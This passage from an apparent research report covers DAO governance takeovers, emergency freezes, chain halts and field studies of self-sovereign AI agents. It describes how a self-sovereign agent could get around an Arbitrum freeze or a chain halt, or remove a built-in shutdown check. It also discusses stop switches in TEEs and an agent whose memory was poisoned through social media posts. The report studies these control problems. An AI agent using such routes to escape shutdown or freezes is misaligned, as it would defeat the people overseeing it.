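The witnesses feared that Sun would not keep the company's promises. Later that month they changed the software to stop the stake from voting or moving. On March 2 three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used their customers' deposits to vote for candidates who supported Sun. Those candidates took all 20 leading positions and removed the freeze. Binance's chief executive said the company had thought it was approving a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days, and opponents of the takeover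 won back some of the seats, but neither side had enough of them to settle the dispute.

On March 20 many of the members left. They copied the blockchain, named the copy Hive and gave holders the same balances they had on Steem, except for the company and a few others. In May the witnesses who remained on Steem changed its rules to take about $5 million worth of tokens from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to people who had opposed the takeover.

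Sun had a reasonable complaint about the first freeze. He had paid for the tokens, nothing in the code restricted them, and the witnesses disabled them before he had used them to vote. The witnesses could reply that the community had tolerated such a large stake only because of the promises that came with it. Members saw those promises as part of Steem's purpose, but the promises lasted only as long as the company's owner chose to honour them.

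Exchanges could decide votes elsewhere too. Pahari and colleagues estimate that centralized exchanges hold more than 10% of the eligible tokens in an average DAO. In 2022 Binance registered to vote at Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Lido doesn't require voters to register, and Binance is its largest holder. Pahari and colleagues conclude that Binance could guarantee the result of a vote there. They recommend software that would let exchanges pass voting rights on to their customers, as some stockbrokers do for shareholders.

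### Compound: a narrow win and a settlement

Compound is a lending protocol on Ethereum, and holders of a token called COMP govern it. In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known as Humpy, asked Compound to invest in their own product, goldCOMP. Token holders rejected the idea in May and again on July 19, according to Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce*. The group submitted a third version five days later.

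The proposal, still available as Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), requested 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, for one year. To answer earlier objections, it placed the money in a contract that let the Golden Boys invest or withdraw it only with permission from Compound's voters. But the same proposal gave them permission to invest, and only they could carry out a withdrawal. Wintermute, a trading firm active in Compound's governance, objected that even if the DAO voted to get its money back, it would have to trust the Golden Boys to return it.

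The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reported that the proposal passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) traced the votes to 29 accounts. These accounts had received more than 560,000 COMP through exchanges over the previous four months and had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Forum members had expected the group to have about 325,000. About 82% of the votes in favour came in the last 34 minutes of voting, too late for most opponents to respond. Opposition had also shrunk with each proposal, perhaps because people assumed the third would fail like the first two.

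People disagreed about whether this was an attack, since nobody had broken into anything. Michael Lewellen, Compound's security adviser at OpenZeppelin, said it could be considered one if the group persisted against the will of all the other delegates. Humpy called talk of stealing "wrongful & misleading" and pointed to the limits in the contract. One person Humpy had named as a signer for the group hadn't known about the vote, but described the group's members as "self-serving but good actors" who probably meant to make money for everybody.

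The dispute was more serious because the payment equalled 73% of the votes that had just won. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported estimates that it would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later decisions. A bloc that can use a winning vote to give itself more voting power may need only that one win to control later votes.

Compound's team prepared a second proposal as a fallback. According to The Defiant, another crypto news outlet, it would have used a wallet under the team's control to replace the voting contract and remove the power of the delegate behind the first proposal. Humpy cancelled the investment before it took effect, so the fallback wasn't needed. In return, Compound's side offered a staking product that would share some of the protocol's income with COMP holders. Blockworks reported that this was already on Compound's roadmap and that the DAO had agreed only to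 consider it. OpenZeppelin later wrote that Compound had introduced fee sharing.

The $24 million stayed in the treasury, and the bloc got a promise of income that other holders could share. Members later gave a trusted party the power to veto proposals. In the same paper, Pahari and colleagues found that seven of the 48 DAOs they studied, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, still had all three of Compound's weaknesses: bought tokens gave immediate voting power, last-minute votes could decide the result, and nobody could stop a harmful proposal.

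### When buying influence is legitimate

Buying votes is sometimes legitimate. Investors buy shares in a badly run company to change its strategy, and the other shareholders often benefit. Large holders also have more reason than small ones to read proposals. A DAO that sells voting tokens to anyone has little reason to object when a buyer votes with them. The people paying for votes at Curve do so openly, and the sellers know what they are selling.

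A DAO's purpose should also change sometimes, because founders make mistakes and circumstances change. The case against locking in today's values also applies to a DAO's first mission statement. If the members of a lending protocol decide after open debate that it should do something else, treating that decision as capture would give the founders permanent authority over other people's money.

The comparison with companies has a weakness, however. Company law commonly restricts directors and controlling shareholders who deal with their own company, and large investors in listed companies usually have to disclose their holdings. A DAO may have neither protection. Low turnout adds to the problem, because it lets a bloc control a decision while owning little of what is at stake. Suppose a bloc owns a share *s* of all the tokens, and a proposal costs the DAO an amount *L* while giving the bloc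 a private benefit *B*. The bloc gains whenever

$$B > sL.$$

At Compound, the winning votes amounted to about 6.8% of the 10 million COMP in existence. If the whole $24 million had been lost, the bloc would have borne at most about $1.6 million of the loss, and less because some of its tokens were borrowed. It could have profited from a very bad investment if its own benefit exceeded its share of the loss.

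A useful test is therefore whether a buyer gains in the same way as other holders or through a separate interest. Sharing fees with every holder who stakes passes fairly well. Sending treasury money to the bloc's own product fails, even if the bloc believed in the product. The test requires judging who benefits, which is hard to write into a contract in advance, especially when buyers can hide behind 29 accounts.

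### Nouns and the right to leave

A DAO can also protect its members by letting them leave with their share of the money. Nouns DAO sells one digital collectible, called a Noun, each day and puts the proceeds in a shared treasury. Each Noun carries one vote. Members have spent the money on varied projects, including a global pizza party that cost about $42,000. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2026), in *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs*, report that disagreement over this kind of spending seems to have contributed to a split in September 2023. The owners of 472 Nouns left for a new DAO and took a proportional share of the treasury.

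The arithmetic is fair to both sides. If the treasury holds *T* and there are *N* tokens, members who leave with *n* tokens take *nT/N*. Each remaining token is then backed by

$$\frac{T - nT/N}{N - n} = \frac{T}{N},$$

exactly as before. A hostile majority can then spend only the money of people who chose to stay, provided that members can get out before a decision takes effect. Dissenters don't have to win a vote or persuade anybody that the majority has acted badly.

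Exit did little for the purpose of Nouns. The new DAO never rebuilt a working community. Its rules let owners hand in their Nouns for cash, so for many the split was a way to get their money out. The original DAO continued with a smaller treasury and fewer critics, and has since split twice more. A right to leave can also attract buyers who only want the refund if tokens trade below their share of the treasury, as Yam Finance's did.

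The division was visible in the voting record well before the split. Lloyd and colleagues grouped accounts by how often they voted against each other. Over the last 44 proposals before the first split, 90% of the accounts that would later leave fell into a single group, compared with 47% when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The researchers already knew who had left when they did the analysis, and they studied only one DAO this way, so it is unclear how often a similar pattern would be a false alarm.

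Steem's members had no such procedure, yet their departure preserved more of what they valued. They left as a working community, with operators and software developers, and set up a network where they could carry on as before. They could copy the blockchain because its records were public. A treasury can't be copied this way, so a DAO whose purpose depends on a large common fund loses part of that fund each time members use their right to leave.

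## Emergency freezes, halts and planned shutdowns

A right to leave protects members who see danger coming, but once a thief has the money, somebody has to stop the thief. On a blockchain, only the holder of a private key is supposed to be able to move the assets that key controls. In 2026 people got around this restriction several times, some by using emergency powers that a dozen individuals shared and others by switching off a whole blockchain.

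### How Arbitrum's council took ether from a thief

Arbitrum One is a network built on top of Ethereum, which hosts its core contracts. Its token holders vote on changes to the network and elect a 12-person security council. Nine council members can replace the core contracts immediately, without a token-holder vote.

On April 18, 2026, a thief took about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token meant to be backed by ether. The thief got a bridge, a service that carries tokens between blockchains, to release 116,500 unbacked rsETH. According to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026), the bridge's maker blamed Kelp for relying on a single verifier, and Kelp replied that this was the maker's default setting. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, classifies the theft as an attack on the governance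 around an application rather than a hack of its code in the usual sense.

Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council removed them. The council changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it could issue a transaction in the thief's name without the thief's key. It then sent the ether to a holding address and restored the original contract, all in one indivisible operation. Afterwards, only a decision by Arbitrum's voters could release the ether.

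The post dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 21, probably by mistake. DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same hour on April 20, when it was already April 21 in Europe, and Arbitrum announced the freeze on April 21. The council therefore acted two to three days after the theft, so one forum member's praise for its acting "within hours" can only describe the final stage.

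Consultation and debate help explain the delay. Arbitrum said the council had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity. Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours" of technical, practical, ethical and political debate, and said that nine of the 12 members had backed the freeze. Nine was the minimum required, so one more refusal would have left the ether with the thief. The council recovered about a quarter of what KelpDAO had lost, because it could reach only what the thief had left on Arbitrum.

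### Seven weeks to release the money, and a rival claim

Returning the ether was much slower than taking it. On April 25, the company behind the lending protocol Aave, where the thief had used rsETH as security for loans, proposed with KelpDAO and others that the money go towards restoring rsETH's backing. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), an Arbitrum improvement proposal, sets out the timetable:

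| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Informal poll | 7 |
| Wait before voting | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14 |
| Wait on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Passing the decision to Ethereum | at least 7 |
| Wait on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | about 49 |

Several participants worried that people with open loans on Aave could not wait seven weeks. They also disagreed about which victims should benefit, a choice that Arbitrum's voters had gained through a power meant for stopping a thief. One delegate wanted Arbitrum's own users to recover everything before anyone else received a share, because Arbitrum's voters alone could decide where the ether went. Others replied that the money had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury, so Arbitrum's users had no special claim to it.

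Families with three unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea, worth more than $877 million before interest, then also claimed the ether. They argued that North Korea was behind the theft and therefore owned the ether. On May 1 a federal court in New York granted their request to bar the DAO from moving it, as Unchained reported. The DAO had no office to receive the papers, so the families' lawyer posted them in its forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). Aave LLC, another Aave company, asked the court to lift the order. It argued that a thief does not own what he steals, and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement anyway, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026).

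On May 8 Judge Margaret Garnett let the vote go ahead, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* post quotes the order as protecting anyone who voted on the transfer or took part in it. The restraint would follow the ether to its new holder, so Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), as amended on May 11, named Aave LLC as the recipient, which would hold the ether while the court decided who owned it. In the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread, L2BEAT's governance team said it had voted in favour and denied that the court had compelled the DAO. Another voter called the transfer the most practical route but wanted a standing policy for frozen assets.

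A court order would have been of little use to the families while an anonymous thief held the only key. After the freeze, identifiable people had power over the ether, and a judge could restrain them. Aave Labs promised to cover the council members' legal costs and losses without a cap, except in cases of fraud or willful misconduct. Ordinary delegates got much weaker protection, and one objected that delegates should not have to weigh their own legal exposure before voting. A successful freeze exposes a council's members to lawsuits, which may make the next council slower to act.

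### Speed against a power over every address

The case for the freeze is that nobody expects a thief to leave $71 million in place for the 49 days in the timetable above. Robby Greenfield made a similar argument in reply to the council's post, saying that Aave's voters could not adjust its risk settings quickly enough when rsETH lost value that same week. Defenders add that Arbitrum never hid the council's existence and that the voters kept the final decision about the money.

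Greenfield supported the freeze but pointed out that the same method would work on any address. The code did not limit it to thieves, and nine signatures would be enough to use it again. Another commenter called the council's authority narrow because it had only moved the funds and put the contract back, but that describes only how the council had used its authority. Forum members therefore asked for published rules on what justifies an emergency action, who may request one, and what the council must disclose afterwards. Such rules would help people judge the council, but the code would not enforce them.

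The council needs its wider power for most of its work, although limiting it to freezing would be safer. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) records that in October 2025 the council repaired a bug in two Arbitrum networks 2 hours and 7 minutes after the Foundation alerted it. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how in May 2026 the council took almost three days to fix a flaw in the voters' own timelock. Someone could have used the flaw to give up the role through which proposals enter the timelock. Neither problem put users' money at risk. A council that could only freeze addresses could not have made either repair.

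The council soon used this precedent. On October 29, 2026, thieves robbed the exchange Binance, and the council moved some of the proceeds out of an Arbitrum address either that day, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), or on October 30, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). The assets were worth about $30 million. Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) describes how the freeze revived the argument over who controls upgrades.

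Binance asked for the assets back on November 5. The vote met its quorum of 150 million ARB on December 2 and was due to close on December 4, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. Even if the vote succeeded, the assets would therefore stay in place until at least December 22, nearly eight weeks after the freeze. Legal restraints could hold them longer.

This second freeze included 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, equal to half of the quorum. The council took those tokens from a thief, but it can evidently take votes as well as money, even though voters are supposed to be the check on the council.

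### Validators halt the Cosmos Hub

A blockchain without a council can still stop if its operators stop running it. One example is Neutron, the fading blockchain where votes worth $20,200 controlled $9.5 million. It belongs to Cosmos, a family of connected blockchains centred on the Cosmos Hub.

The takeover happened on September 22, 2026, through a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". The title is not evidence that an AI agent was involved. Neutron allows expedited proposals, and the attacker committed the newly bought tokens 12 minutes before this one closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). The vote gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop.

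Neutron's operators paused their chain shortly afterwards. By then the attacker had moved some of the money to the Cosmos Hub as ATOM, the Hub's own token, so the Hub's validators, the operators who check transactions and add blocks, stopped that chain too in order to catch the stolen assets. All the Hub's users lost access until the validators restarted it 24 hours and 48 minutes later. In an official statement quoted in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026), the Hub's team stressed that nobody had exploited the Hub itself.

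The validators also moved the attacker's ATOM. White reports that about 1.73 million ATOM went to a wallet shared by several companies that run validators, while Whale Alert gives 1.23 million. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. Toon estimates that $5 million was trapped on Neutron, $2.2 million in ATOM was on the Hub, $1.8 million reached Ethereum and $0.3 million was in a transfer still pending. These add up to $9.3 million, Toon's total for the two applications. On these figures, the halts kept about four-fifths of the money from the attacker.

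Stopping such a chain takes less voting power than rewriting it. On chains built with Cosmos software, validators holding more than two-thirds of the voting power must approve every block. Validators with one-third can therefore halt the chain by withholding approval, but they can't take anyone's tokens, because restarting the chain with changed balances requires the support of more than two-thirds.

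Halts have become fairly common among Cosmos chains. In August 2026, attackers used a flaw in shared Cosmos software against four blockchains, and the company Cosmos Labs advised the chains it had contacted to ask their validators to halt. MANTRA restarted after about 30 hours with users' balances unchanged, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos EVM security incident prompts multiple chains to halt* (2026). KiiChain lost tokens worth $9 million and called the loss avoidable. Validators halted the Cosmos Hub again around the start of December to repair a flaw that nobody had exploited (CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026)).

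A halt can also improve the victims' bargaining position. On September 6, attackers withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, about $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a side network for Bitcoin. The network halted and disabled the machines that connect it to Bitcoin, leaving the attackers fewer ways to cash out. They claimed to be well-meaning researchers, returned 3,400 bitcoin after negotiation, and kept 600, worth about $48 million. White suggests that the 600 were probably a reward for finding the flaw. If so, the attackers chose the size of the reward while they held the bitcoin.

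### Shutdowns designed in advance

MakerDAO closed its first stablecoin, later known as Sai, in a planned shutdown. In November 2019 it launched a replacement that could accept collateral besides ether. Users had about six months to move before the old system shut down on May 12, 2020, after a vote by holders of MKR, MakerDAO's governance token. The shutdown fixed the exchange rate between Sai and ether. Anyone who still held Sai could then exchange it for ether from the system's collateral, and borrowers could take back any collateral exceeding their debts.

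The replacement had an emergency version of the same procedure. Members could trigger it without winning a vote by together giving up 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the supply at the time. They lost those tokens for good, so nobody could do it cheaply or with a loan that had to be repaid. The trigger could close the system and start paying out the collateral, but it could not change the rules or send the collateral to whoever used it. An attacker willing to lose the tokens could still have destroyed a healthy system this way.

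This arrangement suits a stablecoin unusually well because the founders could write down in advance what everyone should receive at the end. A venture fund with half-finished projects has no such formula. MakerDAO also depended on its users having an alternative to move to, as Liquity's users had when its team asked them to leave.

Companies that run whole blockchains have less reason to be so careful, and an immutable contract on such a chain lasts only as long as the company is willing to pay for the machines. Igloo, the company behind the Pudgy Penguins collectibles, will close its blockchain Abstract on December 15, 2026, after losing at least $10 million on it in under two years. Anything left there after that date will become inaccessible (White, *Pudgy Penguins company shuts down its Abstract blockchain*). The chain held about $76 million when Igloo announced the closure, and some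 users complained that they had too little time to leave. The team behind another chain, Blast, decided to close it because it cost more to run than it earned (White, *Blur NFT marketplace to shut down*).

### Whoever can stop a system can usually rewrite it

| Case | Who could act | What they stopped | Time taken | Who could have abused the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | A thief's use of 30,766 ether | Two to three days after the theft | The same nine, against any address |
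| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | The chains' validators | Two whole chains | Soon after the attack; Hub down for nearly 25 hours | One-third of voting power, to block the Hub; over two-thirds, to move anyone's tokens |
| Unnamed DAO, August 2026 | Binance raised the alarm | A proposal threatening $1.2 million | Found with under 48 hours left | Anyone able to cancel its proposals |
| MakerDAO, 2020 | MKR voters | The first stablecoin | About six months | A winning bloc, by closing it early or on bad terms |
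| Abstract, December 2026 | Igloo, its owner | A whole chain | Notice until December 15 | Igloo |

In the August case, unlike the others, Binance acted as a lookout, and it says it helped neutralize the threat. Faridi attributes the danger partly to a low threshold for submitting proposals, which let an outsider put a hostile one to a vote. A lookout needs no power over the DAO, but someone who has that power must respond in time. Term Finance's depositors had seven days to use their veto, but nobody raised an alarm.

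Small groups can stop things quickly because few people have to agree, but this also means that few people are needed to abuse the power. Suppose a council has *n* members and needs *k* signatures. A stop fails if *n* − *k* + 1 members refuse or can't be reached, while an abuse takes *k* members who are dishonest, under threat or careless with their keys. Arbitrum's council has 12 members and needs nine signatures, so four members can prevent a rescue and nine can take anybody's ether. If five signatures were enough, it would take eight members refusing or being unreachable to prevent a rescue, but a thief would need to corrupt or hack only five.

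A broad vote is harder to corrupt when turnout is high, but it would have come far too late for KelpDAO. Ethereum's users took 33 days to reverse the 2016 theft from The DAO, and they had that long only because the fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money. Attackers can also exploit faster voting, as they did with Beanstalk's emergency provision and Neutron's expedited proposals.

Designers can ease the conflict by separating the power to stop from the power to rewrite. MakerDAO's emergency trigger did this, and so does a guardian who can cancel proposals but not make them. The Cosmos Hub does it partly, because halting the chain and changing a balance have different thresholds. Whoever holds the stopping power can still obstruct everyone else, but that usually does less harm than losing the treasury. But pausing a system does not repair a faulty contract, and the repair requires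 the power to rewrite.

### Which of these stops would reach an AI agent

The Arbitrum council could take a self-sovereign agent's ether as easily as it took a thief's, if the ether was on Arbitrum and somebody had identified the address. The agent would keep running on its rented machines. If it kept a quarter of its reserves on Arbitrum, as KelpDAO's thief did with the stolen value, a freeze would reduce reserves covering 100 days of costs to 75 days' worth. An agent that earned its own running costs could recover by giving its customers a new address on another network, where the council would have no power.

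A chain halt would be even less of an obstacle. It would delay everyone's payments, including the agent's, by a day or so, and few hosts would evict a customer for paying a day late. A longer halt would hurt the agent, but every other user would be pressing the validators to end it.

A shutdown built in from the start could do more. An agent's software might check a contract before each task and stop if it found a stop signal, and an attestation could show outsiders that a given copy ran this check. Copies on ordinary machines couldn't prove this, and an agent that revises its own software might remove the check. The founders would also have to decide who could set the signal, and a token vote would let people buy that power.

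After the Binance theft, ordinary institutions froze far more than any council did. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) reports that US agencies and private partners had frozen more than $2.7 billion by mid-November, about 90 times what Arbitrum's council held. Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The same institutions could freeze the funds of an agent that used stablecoins and exchanges. To end the agent itself, though, someone would have to find each machine running a copy and persuade or compel its owner to switch it off.

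## What field studies of self-sovereign AI agents have found

The agents that researchers have studied so far would have been easier to stop than an organization that nobody can shut down. In separate studies, teams have followed a breeding experiment from its launch until one agent was left, interviewed builders, and traced the money of trading agents and their investors. These studies give a fairly clear picture of the agents that sought publicity, but they can't rule out an independent agent that nobody has noticed.

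### Truth Terminal and its proposed trustees

Hu and colleagues date the trend to June 17, 2024, when a chatbot called Truth Terminal appeared. Andy Ayrey, an AI artist, created it as performance art. It gained a following on Twitter, now X, with provocative and absurd posts. It asked for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. GOAT, a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency) associated with the agent, later reached a valuation of about $1 billion.

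Accounts differ on who launched GOAT. Hu and colleagues credit Truth Terminal's fans, while *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that the agent issued it. Hu and Rong worked on both papers. If fans launched it, the agent became rich largely because of what other people did, so its wealth is weak evidence that an AI can support itself.

Ayrey then considered setting up a charitable trust to hold Truth Terminal's assets, with human trustees to guide the agent's development. He joked that the agent was like a teenage boy who blew up letterboxes when bored. Hu and colleagues take the plan as a sign of how hard such an agent may be to govern. The plan also suggests how much control Ayrey still had, because he couldn't have put the assets into a trust without some power over them. The trust would have put the agent under someone's control, which is nearly the opposite of self-sovereignty.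 As Hu and colleagues point out, the plan also depended on a willing creator. Other people can launch agents without appointing trustees.

### Spore.fun and its rule for stopping failing agents

Spore.fun was a more ambitious attempt. The team behind Phala Network, which rents out machines with TEEs for cryptocurrency, launched it on December 25, 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent issued its own memecoin and paid for computing with the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring, with small random changes to settings such as how often they posted. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common treasury. Under the founders' rules, only AI could create AI, and humans could watch and trade but not intervene.

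Hu and Rong studied the experiment through blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent and two interviews with core developers. The original agent had 13 descendants, in four generations of two, six, four and one. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent survived, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

Much of the trouble came from "snipers", traders and bots that watched the parents' public wallets and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and ruined the first launches. A hasty fix spread the money over seven possible launches, but legitimate users complained, and a third version tested several coins before announcing one. The rules limited humans to watching, but the developers presumably made these two changes, which were needed within a few months, since Hu and Rong don't credit the agents with them.

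Outsiders could also influence the agents without touching their code or keys. Every message the original agent received on X went into its memory and could affect what it wrote later. One developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers had flooded the agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the token. Taking over a DAO usually requires votes, but anyone with a social media account could try to change what this agent believed.

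The same developer said the team had added a stop switch: the server would stop running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. The published rule was slightly different, requiring an agent to reach a target in time, but in both versions, whether an agent keeps running depends on the price of a memecoin.

Such a rule avoids giving one person the power to shut agents down, but it doesn't test whether an agent's values are good. A dishonest agent would survive and reproduce if it excited its audience, even as harmless but dull agents stopped. A rich supporter could also keep an agent running by buying its coin, much as money can distort a token vote. The rule depends on a server to carry it out. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative-design paper about agents that outlive their owners, cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human could stop, but the developer's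 account makes that hard to accept.

### Why builders want agents that nobody controls

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues held 60- to 90-minute interviews with 13 people with experience of deploying such agents. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum.

The builders mostly wanted to remove people who might cheat. One developer said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. Another argued that nobody should deposit money with an agent without proof that its makers had left no back door, and saw TEEs as the only way to provide it. Others disliked that a company could edit an agent whenever it wanted.

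Some also valued permanence. "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy," said the creator of a blockchain social app, who added that nobody would have to wake up at three in the morning to sign a transaction. This is the case for lock-in on a small scale, and it assumes that the policy will still be suitable after the people who understood it have left.

The interviewees disagreed about what counts as a decentralized agent. Several described an agent that runs without human intervention and that nobody can easily edit. A manager at a financial-services project objected that the models and the logic connecting them run outside the blockchain, and that the agents interact on centralized platforms.

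Even an unusually independent agent could be changed from outside. The developer who described Spore.fun's stop switch said that the agent ran entirely inside a TEE and that its makers couldn't open its email or Twitter account. But he also described a system of keys for controlling updates, which one person, a group of signers or a DAO could hold. An agent set up this way resembles an upgradeable contract, because whoever controls the updates can change what it does, even if its makers can't post in its name.

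These interviews are better evidence of builders' motives than of how their agents behave. Hu and colleagues found participants by emailing known developers and asking them for referrals, so many may share a background. Nearly all the participants were building or selling the technology. The researchers did not seek out people who had bought an agent's token or been harmed by an agent, and they acknowledge that their sample is small and may be biased.

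### A stop switch restores the control that builders wanted to remove

Builders seal an agent off mainly so that users don't have to trust a person who could interfere with it. But language models make mistakes and outsiders can mislead them, and a faulty agent keeps running if nobody can intervene. Giving someone the power to intervene means users have to trust that person. One interviewee said that it is very difficult to have a stop switch inside a TEE, and Hu and colleagues explain that this applies unless the builders include one from the start.

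Giving someone the power to halt an agent but not to move its money eases the dilemma without removing it. Investors who fear theft need to know that nobody can take the money, and a person who can only halt the agent can't take it. MakerDAO's emergency shutdown relied on the same distinction between stopping a system and redirecting its funds. A malicious person with the power to halt the agent could still sabotage it or demand payment to leave it running, so investors would still need some trust in whoever holds that power.

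The interviewees proposed several compromises. One wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Another suggested a group of signers who could approve upgrades and freeze an agent. This group would be similar to a DAO's security council and have the same weaknesses.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he whose X account and Ethereum wallet credentials stayed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that no developer could act as the agent during its run. The design also included a timed-release recovery window, which limits how long people are locked out, so a mistake in the design need not be permanent. But a delay long enough to reassure users may also be long enough for a faulty agent to do damage.

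People also need evidence that a stop switch has worked. A developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that it is "technically very difficult" to prove that an agent has shut down permanently. An attestation can show that a program is running on a particular chip, but there is no comparable way to show that it isn't running anywhere. Investigators could watch the agent's known wallets, though an empty or inactive wallet doesn't prove that nobody has kept a copy of the agent. Regulators and victims may have to settle for cutting the agent off from money and customers and watching for its return.

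### Trading agents whose independence nobody could verify

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on what such agents do. Yu, Zhao and Sui started with more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and identified 1,035 that described themselves as using AI to trade or invest. They then profiled ten, which they chose for their size and different strategies rather than at random.

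Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies such as moving deposits between lending pools, and five gave advice or simulated trades. All three active traders had public wallets, but Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the software had started each trade or a person had signed it, because a blockchain records which key approved a payment but not who decided to make it. They could not confirm independent trading at any of the ten.

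Investors usually can't check whether a human holds an agent's keys. This doesn't prove that people are secretly in charge, but it undermines the builders' argument that investors can trust an agent because no human holds its keys. For example, Hu and colleagues describe ai16z, later renamed Eliza, as an investment fund fully managed by an agent that takes advice from token holders, but Yu and colleagues couldn't verify that its trades were autonomous.

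In interviews, the teams behind two leading agent platforms also described limits on what agents can do. More than 17,000 agents had launched on one of the platforms, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025, but its team said that most were basic connections to other software and few were capable of advanced execution. The team behind the other, ElizaOS, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams had a commercial interest in presenting their agents as independent, which makes these admissions more credible.

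Allen and colleagues argue that holding a wallet does not make an agent independent. They add that ordinary financial companies can also let software make payments without a person approving each one, although payments on a blockchain can be harder to censor.

### Losses among the people who bought the tokens

Yu and colleagues also tracked gains and losses on the tokens of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. A total of 925,323 wallets had bought or received these tokens. By the end of February 2026, the wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million, counting both completed sales and the value of the tokens they still held. At the peak, they had a combined gain of more than $2 billion.

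The following table combines the paper's figures for each project. The net results for Aiccelerate DAO, ai16z and the seven smaller projects are the average result multiplied by the number of holders.

| Project | Holders | Median result | Share who lost money | Net result for all holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 78% | about −$166 million |
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 67% | about −$5 million |
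| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 66% | +$8.4 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 54% | +$24.1 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$21.05 to $0 | 37% to 84% | about −$54 million |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the holders but accounts for about 87% of the net loss, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical buyer lost, which was a few dollars or less. The net loss is also much smaller than the amount transferred between holders. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, which implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion.

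These figures are estimates. The researchers used daily balances, so they couldn't distinguish a purchase from a gift or from a transfer between two wallets with the same owner. Their data also covered only one boom and its collapse, when the agents' tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks.

The losses matter for the agents' survival as well as for investor protection. Qu and colleagues note that most of these agents have a single source of income, usually a memecoin. Such an agent needs people to keep buying its coin, and most holders in this sample lost money. A token's price is also a poor guide to what its agent can earn. Axelrod, one of the three active traders, had a token that was once worth $22.7 million in total, but the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244. Under a stopping rule like Spore.fun's, the token's total value would have determined whether Axelrod was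 stopped.

### Whether agents can pay their own way

The 11 projects' treasuries were still $34.3 million ahead at the end of February 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents can earn money. The gain was mostly on paper, and the treasuries held many small, thinly traded tokens that might not fetch their quoted price. It also doesn't show that an AI made the successful investments. Truth Terminal's treasury had lost money, even though its token holders were ahead overall.

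There is little evidence about agents doing ordinary work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which one leading agent succeeded at only 2.5%. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post.

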